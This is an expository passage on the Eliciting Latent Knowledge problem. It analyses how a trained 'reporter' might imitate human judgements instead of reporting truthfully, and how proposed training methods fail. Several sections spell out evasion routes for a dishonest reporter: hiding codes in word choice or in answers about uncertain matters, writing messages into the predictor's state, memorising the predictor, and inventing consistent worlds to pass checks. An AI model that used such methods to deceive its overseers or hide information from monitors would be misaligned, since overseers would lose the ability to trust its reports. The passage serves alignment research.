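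A reporter can pass both tests and still be dishonest. The human simulator would pass the first because it needs the predictor's forecast of the video, which an untrained predictor can't supply, so its answers would change. It would fail the second only if developers found two cases that look the same to a person but differ in what happens to the diamond. They can't identify such a pair without already knowing about the theft.

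Asking the reader several times and keeping only consistent answers has a similar weakness. In the Taboo game, Bauer and colleagues raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% by requiring at least eight of ten attempts to agree, which left answers for only 19.4% of cases. This removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it would not remove the errors of a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

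Changing the predictor's activations could give independent evidence about the reporter if developers restricted the map and tested it on unfamiliar cases. But this works only if the change affects the forecast. If a thief has put an intact screen in front of the camera, moving the diamond in the predictor's model of the room should leave the forecast unchanged, whether the reporter has found the right variable or invented one.

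## If an honest reporter has bounded complexity, can training find it?

Splitting a question into sub-questions can limit how complex a reporter must be to answer it honestly. The limit places the honest reporter in a finite set of programs. Training still has to select it from that set, without labels for the cases where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree. Hudson's 2022 analysis of this selection builds on an argument by the alignment researcher Leo Gao.

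### Training as a prior and a set of labels

The argument models training as a prior combined with labelled data. The prior gives every candidate reporter a probability before training. Training then eliminates each reporter that gets a label wrong and outputs the most probable one left. Gradient descent has no explicit prior, but it favours some networks over others. The prior represents this bias, together with any penalty on length or running time.

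Hudson considers a trained predictor and one question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Each data point pairs a sequence of actions with the correct answer, and developers restore the vault to its starting state before collecting the next. People can't give different labels to two sequences that look the same to them. Labelling also takes work, so the number of labels is limited.

If the direct translator can be arbitrarily complex, the prior has to divide a total probability of one among infinitely many reporters, so on average their probabilities shrink as complexity rises. Suppose one-bit programs get a total of 1/2, two-bit programs get 1/4 and so on, with each total shared equally among programs of that length. Each program of *n* bits then gets 4⁻ⁿ, so a million-bit translator starts at 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a longer one starts lower still. The data would have to rule out every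 reporter that starts with a higher probability. Developers could raise the translator's probability in advance only if they already knew what it looked like, and then they wouldn't need to search for it.

A bound removes this difficulty. If the translator has at most a million bits, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ candidates, and the prior can give them all the same probability. Suppose every wrong reporter answered at random. Each yes-or-no label would eliminate about half of those remaining, so about a million labels would leave one wrong reporter on average, and 20 more would reduce that average to about one in a million.

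But the human simulator doesn't answer at random. It gets every label right, so more labels of the same kind will never eliminate it.

### A two-step search

Hudson sketches a search that uses the bound against the human simulator:

1. Developers collect enough labels to eliminate every reporter within the bound except direct translators and human simulators. They reject any other survivors by inspecting them.
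2. They make the labellers' reasoning more complex until even the simplest program that imitates it exceeds the bound.

For example, if the translator needs at most a million bits and the human simulator needs 600,000, developers would have to add more than 400,000 bits to the human simulator so that only the translator is left.

Hudson doubts that either step would work. The labels cover only situations that people can judge, so a reporter can match them all and give nonsense elsewhere. Suppose people can label plans of up to 100 actions. A reporter could answer honestly for those plans and give the opposite answer for longer ones. Its answers about longer plans would match neither what happened nor what a person would believe. Another reporter could switch at 101 actions, another at 102, and each would need only a few bits more than the translator. Developers could reject these reporters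 by inspection only if they found the switching condition in a network that may have millions of parameters.

In the second step, people must reason in a more complex way, and the extra reasoning must change their answers. Otherwise, a human simulator could leave it out. People could learn new concepts by doing science, or do longer calculations with the concepts they have. Longer calculations increase running time but may add very little description length, so they would help mainly if the bound is on time.

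Developers also couldn't tell how much complexity they had added, because a program may reach the same answers by a shortcut. Adding the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes almost a million additions, but a short formula gives the same total in three operations. Proving that no shortcut exists is hard in general. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of axioms can prove lower limits on description length only up to some fixed number of bits.

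Hudson asks why anyone would need the reporter if people could already answer questions using a procedure more complex than translation. One reason is that people might manage the procedure for a few thousand training questions but not for every plan the SmartVault's search considers. But even a few thousand answers might take more computation than ARC allows.

Gao was more hopeful about improving people's reasoning in practice. If there is no firm limit on how good people can become at science, and getting there takes few extra resources, they might keep up with their predictors. He also suggested that predictors may use concepts close to human ones, which would keep the translator simple. Either possibility could make ELK work in practice without solving the worst case.

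Some entrants to ELK's prize contest proposed training a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful judges, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on up to *H*(*N*), the most careful one available. They hoped the reporter would extrapolate from this series to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that training may instead produce an imitation of some later judge *H*(*M*), who can still miss certain kinds of tampering. Developers could attach each judge's number to the labels, so that a reporter has to reproduce the early judges' mistakes as well. But a reporter that models where the labels came from has no good answer when given a number that no real judge could have.

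### Why selection must depend on the predictor

Gao argued that in the worst case no method can find the direct translator if it ignores which predictor the reporter is for. Hudson explains this with two predictors that make the same forecasts but differ in what they represent. One represents that a thief has taken the diamond and put up a screen, while the other doesn't represent the theft. An honest reporter for the second predictor would say that the diamond is there. According to Hudson, the same reporter attached to the first predictor would be a human simulator, so a selection rule that ignores the difference between the predictors could choose the right reporter for one and the wrong reporter for the other.

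A commenter objected that a reporter attached to the wrong predictor should give incoherent answers rather than the answers a human simulator would give. This is probably true of most pairs of predictors, because two networks trained from different random starting points usually store information in different places. A reporter that reads the diamond's position in one would read something unrelated in the other.

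Hudson's example works only if the two predictors have matching layouts. Suppose value *A* records whether the camera will show a diamond, and value *B* records whether someone has taken the diamond. The second predictor never uses *B*, because it has learned only that the picture stays the same after certain actions. Its best evidence about the diamond is then *A*, so its honest reporter reads *A*. This reporter still reads *A* and ignores *B* when attached to the first predictor. If the camera still shows a diamond after a theft, the reporter says the diamond is there, as a human simulator would. An early and a late version of the same predictor might have matching layouts, but two unrelated predictors almost certainly wouldn't.

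The objection therefore weakens the example, but Gao's conclusion doesn't depend on that example. The labels rule out a reporter that gives incoherent answers with the predictor in use, but not the human simulator. The human simulator needs only the actions and the forecast video, which can have the same format for every predictor, so one human simulator can work with all predictors, while each predictor may need its own translator.

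A fixed prior then fails because it can favor only a limited number of reporters over the human simulator. If it gives the human simulator a probability of one in a million, fewer than a million reporters can have a higher probability, since the total is one. If more than a million predictors need different translators, the prior must rank some of those translators no higher than the human simulator. A single program that took any predictor's full description as input and worked out the right translation would avoid this problem, but it would contain the general rule for translation that nobody has been able to write.

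Even if the translator has bounded complexity, training still has to use information about the predictor to find it. Hudson thinks the bound makes this easier, because developers only have to distinguish the translator from a finite number of alternatives. A penalty on the reporter's length or speed doesn't use information about the predictor, and Hudson says most early ELK proposals have this defect.

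### What the formal results assume

Friedl and colleagues prove related results about what feedback can achieve. They call a system "robustly capable" if it gets the highest possible expected reward in every set of conditions under consideration. Their impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator's feedback is always correct during training but would be wrong under some other conditions. It also assumes that the training strategy is "indifferent", meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any system that is robustly capable in training.

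The proof constructs a system whose goal is to match the evaluator's judgement everywhere. During training, matching the evaluator and telling the truth earn the same reward, so an indifferent strategy may produce this system. The system gives wrong answers wherever the evaluator would make a mistake.

The theorem doesn't rule out a prior that reliably prefers the direct translator, because a strategy with that prior would not be indifferent. It shows that correct feedback can't replace such a prior. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the developers use the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Their setting therefore has no ontology mismatch, and an honest reporter would need no translation. Feedback still can't guarantee honesty in that setting, so a low upper bound on the complexity of translation wouldn't guarantee it either.

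If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, the result can be worse. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake "learnable" if the system's best guess about the evaluator's judgement differs from its best guess about the truth. If people mislabel 5% of thefts at random, the true answer is still the most likely label, so honesty earns the most reward. But if they mislabel every theft that involves a screen, and the system can detect screens, the false answer is the most likely label for those thefts, and every robustly capable system gives it. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues also assume that a system's answers affect only its reward, not the rest of its environment, and that the best policy changes with conditions.

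They also prove a more encouraging result under similar assumptions. If the information available to a system settles the answer with certainty, and the system performs close enough to the best possible, its best guess will be true. For such a system, honest answers and true answers are the same. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty, but developers can do this only where they can tell which answers are true.

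### Restricting what the reporter reads

The penalty that Christiano and colleagues proposed for reading values computed late, or "downstream", does depend on the predictor, because it uses the order of the predictor's computation. The cause of an observation normally comes before the observation in that order. But the case of the robber who adapts to the camera showed that a predictor can sometimes determine what the owner will believe before it determines what will happen.

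Contest entrants looked for other ways to exploit the difference between causes and observations. Some proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter uses. Others proposed training a second model to reconstruct the video from the activations the reporter had read, and penalising the reporter if this succeeded. The Alignment Research Center found that if the reporter may choose what to read in each situation, both approaches fail in much the same way as the downstream penalty. In some situations, the reporter can determine what a person will believe from fewer activations than it needs to determine the truth, or from activations that make the video harder to reconstruct.

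Developers could instead give the reporter a fixed set of activations for each question. This would work if the predictor always stored information about a given region of the room in the same place. But a predictor might keep a list of statements in an internal language, adding each one as it infers it. The statement about the diamond could then be anywhere in the list, and an honest reporter limited to a fixed set of activations would often miss it.

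Another option is to train many reporters, each on a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections allow translation but not imitation. This becomes unlikely if translation needs many more activations than imitation. Suppose it needs 10,000 times as many, the two use separate activations, and developers keep each activation independently with the same probability. Even at the best probability, only about one selection in 27,000 would include every activation translation needs but leave out at least one that imitation needs. If imitation could use any of several sets of activations, even fewer selections would work. Developers would also have to work out which reporter was honest.

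Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known as "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A trained compressor would keep enough information to answer a large set of questions but too little to reconstruct the video. This would make it harder for the reporter to compute what a person watching the video would believe.

However, the compressor itself could imitate a person. It could work out how likely a person would consider each combination of answers, then use short codes for the likely combinations and long codes for the others. The resulting code would discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person, so it could be more compact than any code that supports direct translation. It would also preserve the person's mistakes.

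The Alignment Research Center doubts that a compressor could always do this in practice, because the simplest method requires considering every possible world. A compressor might find an approximation that takes less computation. The Center expects the best such approximation to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others, so compression could make dishonesty harder without eliminating it.

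### Penalising reporters that fit other predictors

A direct translator relies on the details of one predictor, while a human simulator works with almost any predictor that produces a video. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. Developers would look for the simplest alternative predictor with which the reporter still answered the training questions correctly. The more complex this alternative had to be, the better the reporter's score.

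A human simulator can get a high score by memorising the predictor. It checks whether it is attached to that predictor, imitates people if it is, and outputs nonsense if it isn't, so it works with no other predictor. Memorising a trillion parameters would take many bits, but memorising a predictor based on simple laws might take only 200.

In an even simpler check, the reporter could store only the predictor's size and give nonsense with any smaller predictor. Storing the number one trillion takes 40 bits. The simplest predictor that passes this check is as large as the real one, so the reporter gets the full score without depending on anything about the real predictor except its size.

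A later proposal, the circuit distillation prior, closes this loophole by crediting the reporter for how much it narrows down which predictor it belongs to. Knowing a predictor's size hardly narrows this down, because a vast number of predictors have the same size. The proposal measures complexity by the number of logic gates in a circuit. A human simulator gains nothing by checking individual gates of the predictor, because each check adds at least one gate to the simulator and earns it credit for only one.

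Suppose the human simulator takes its model of people from the predictor and depends on nothing else in it. Under a plain complexity penalty, the direct translator wins only if it is smaller than the human simulator. With the new credit, it wins if

size of translator < size of human simulator + size of the predictor without its model of people.

This connects the selection problem to Christiano's proposed limit on the honest reporter's complexity. If that limit holds for circuit size, and its term for the human model is small enough, the translator should beat this human simulator. If the human simulator has 600 gates, the translator has 60,000 and the rest of the predictor has a million, the translator wins easily. But if the rest of the predictor has only 200 gates, the translator would need fewer than 800 gates to win, and it has 60,000. The method therefore fails in the cases that worry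 ARC most, where translation is much more complex than prediction.

Even when the inequality holds, a dishonest reporter might recognise the predictor with a check much smaller than the predictor, for example by testing the results of a few revealing computations. Such a check would be hard to construct, but nobody has ruled it out. Developers would also need a practical way to find or estimate the smallest predictor that works with a given reporter.

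Two contest entries proposed extending the penalty to reporters that developers could easily modify to work with other predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that a scrambled human simulator, which is hard to modify, would also escape the extended penalty.

### Consistency and continuity

Consistency checks, which look for suspicious patterns across a reporter's answers, also depend on the predictor if they cover many of its forecasts. A dishonest reporter could pass them by imitating people on questions people can answer and inventing a consistent world for everything else. Nothing would make it use the true world rather than one that was simpler or faster to compute.

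Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists. Otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but people normally also rely on assumptions, such as that simple explanations will keep working. The invented world adds to the dishonest reporter's complexity, so the checks favour honesty to some extent. They are enough only if the translator is less complex than the imitation and the invented world combined.

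Sam Marks suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same account of the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Penalising sudden changes would catch the human simulator, provided that developers could recognise when two situations are similar.

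The obvious measure of similarity, how close the predictor's activations are, fails if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because adding the word "not" would barely change its state but greatly change the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change abruptly. The Alignment Research Center knew of no definition of continuity that avoided such problems and reliably favoured the direct translator.

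### Forecasting through the reporter

In the designs so far, the predictor works equally well whether or not the reporter is honest. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for a **knowledge bottleneck**, which makes the forecast depend on the reporter's answers. The first part of their model infers what is happening. The second part, which forecasts the video, has no direct access to this information and must query the reporter. Developers train the second part by rewarding questions that lead to better forecasts. They also train the reporter on questions people have labelled, so that its answers stay close to ordinary language.

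A human simulator should do badly here if it answers only from the first half of the video. Suppose the predictor has inferred that a thief is hiding behind a screen with the diamond and that the screen will rip. An honest reporter can report this, and the forecast will show an empty pedestal. The human simulator would report an ordinary room, and the forecast would be wrong. Training situations that are too difficult for people to understand therefore help select an honest reporter. Nobody can label these situations, but the video shows whether the forecast was right.

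But the reporter could pass on information without people noticing. The forecasting part might query the reporter about the input and use the answer to make its own forecast. The reporter could also hide a code in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in eight equally natural ways, each choice can carry three bits, so 1,000 answers can carry 3,000. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalising long or unpredictable answers and anything that doesn't resemble human conversation. They accept that this doesn't solve the general problem of hidden codes.

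Even short answers with fixed wording can hide a code if people are unsure of the truth. The reporter could, for example, encode information in what it says about the far side of the moon, which the video neither confirms nor contradicts. Developers could avoid such irrelevant questions. But after a possible theft, people are also unsure whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer about tampering as part of the code. The Alignment Research Center regarded this as a substantial extra assumption, so it still awarded prizes to proposals that only this kind of code could defeat.

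A stronger human simulator might not need a code. It could forecast the video, then answer as someone who had watched it would. When a screen shows a picture of the diamond, the answer "the diamond is on the pedestal" is false but helps the forecasting part predict the video correctly. This would take extra computation before the bottleneck, but the bottleneck alone doesn't prevent it.

The bottleneck may also make forecasts worse. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most a thousand bits, and some of what the predictor uses may have no description in human terms. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar hope that a summary in ordinary language will often be enough. If it isn't enough, the design fails ARC's requirement that the model predict about as well as one trained without concern for honesty.

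A related proposal would let the predictor delegate part of its work to an AI system that reasons within the human model. The predictor would describe the situation in human terms, the other system would work out what follows, and the predictor would use the result. Honest descriptions might save the predictor computation. But the predictor could also invent a situation in which a computer in the corner runs the calculation it needs, and everything that happens depends on the output. The other system would do the calculation, and the description would bear almost no relation to the real room.

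### Using the reporter to change the predictor

Demski's prize-winning proposal gives the person who checks the answers information that the reporter lacks. It has four steps:

1. The reporter answers questions about a forecast in which the diamond is safe.
2. A person asks for a different answer to one question, for example that someone has stolen the diamond. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
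3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed values.
4. The reporter receives the new state with no record of the request and answers more questions. The person judges whether the answers fit together.

Suppose the forecast video still shows the diamond after the change. A human simulator that looks only at the video will say the diamond is safe, and the person will know this is wrong because they asked for a theft. Nobody has to carry out or even understand a real undetectable theft. This avoids the weakness of training data made by having one person try to fool another, which is that the deceptions can be only as sophisticated as the people who devise them.

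The proposal works best if each of the reporter's answers depends on a few fixed values in the predictor. If an answer depends on values scattered throughout the state, it is hard to change that answer without disturbing others. Training could also produce a human simulator that treats one part of the state as a place for messages. If that part looks normal, the simulator imitates a person who has watched the video. If it contains a message such as "the diamond is gone", the simulator imitates a person who has also been told about the theft. Writing the message is then the smallest change that produces the requested answer, and all the later answers will be consistent with one another.

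Adding random noise to the state might not erase the message, because the message is short enough to repeat many times. Specifying one of 1,000 questions and a yes-or-no answer takes only 11 bits, so 100 copies take 1,100 bits. If a genuine change to the predictor's account of the theft would alter 10,000 values, writing the message is still the smaller change. Noise could also disturb the many values that the direct translator needs, and so penalise honesty more than dishonesty.

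Developers could instead train two reporters separately, use one to make the change and ask the other about the result. The second reporter wouldn't have learned the first one's code, so developers would be more likely to detect a human simulator. If the answers didn't fit the change, developers would know only that at least one reporter was dishonest, but penalising both would still favour honest reporters over time. The method fails if separately trained reporters tend to develop the same code, or if one can decipher the other's. A high limit on complexity makes deciphering more likely, because a limit high enough to allow a complex direct translator may also allow human simulators that can decipher codes.
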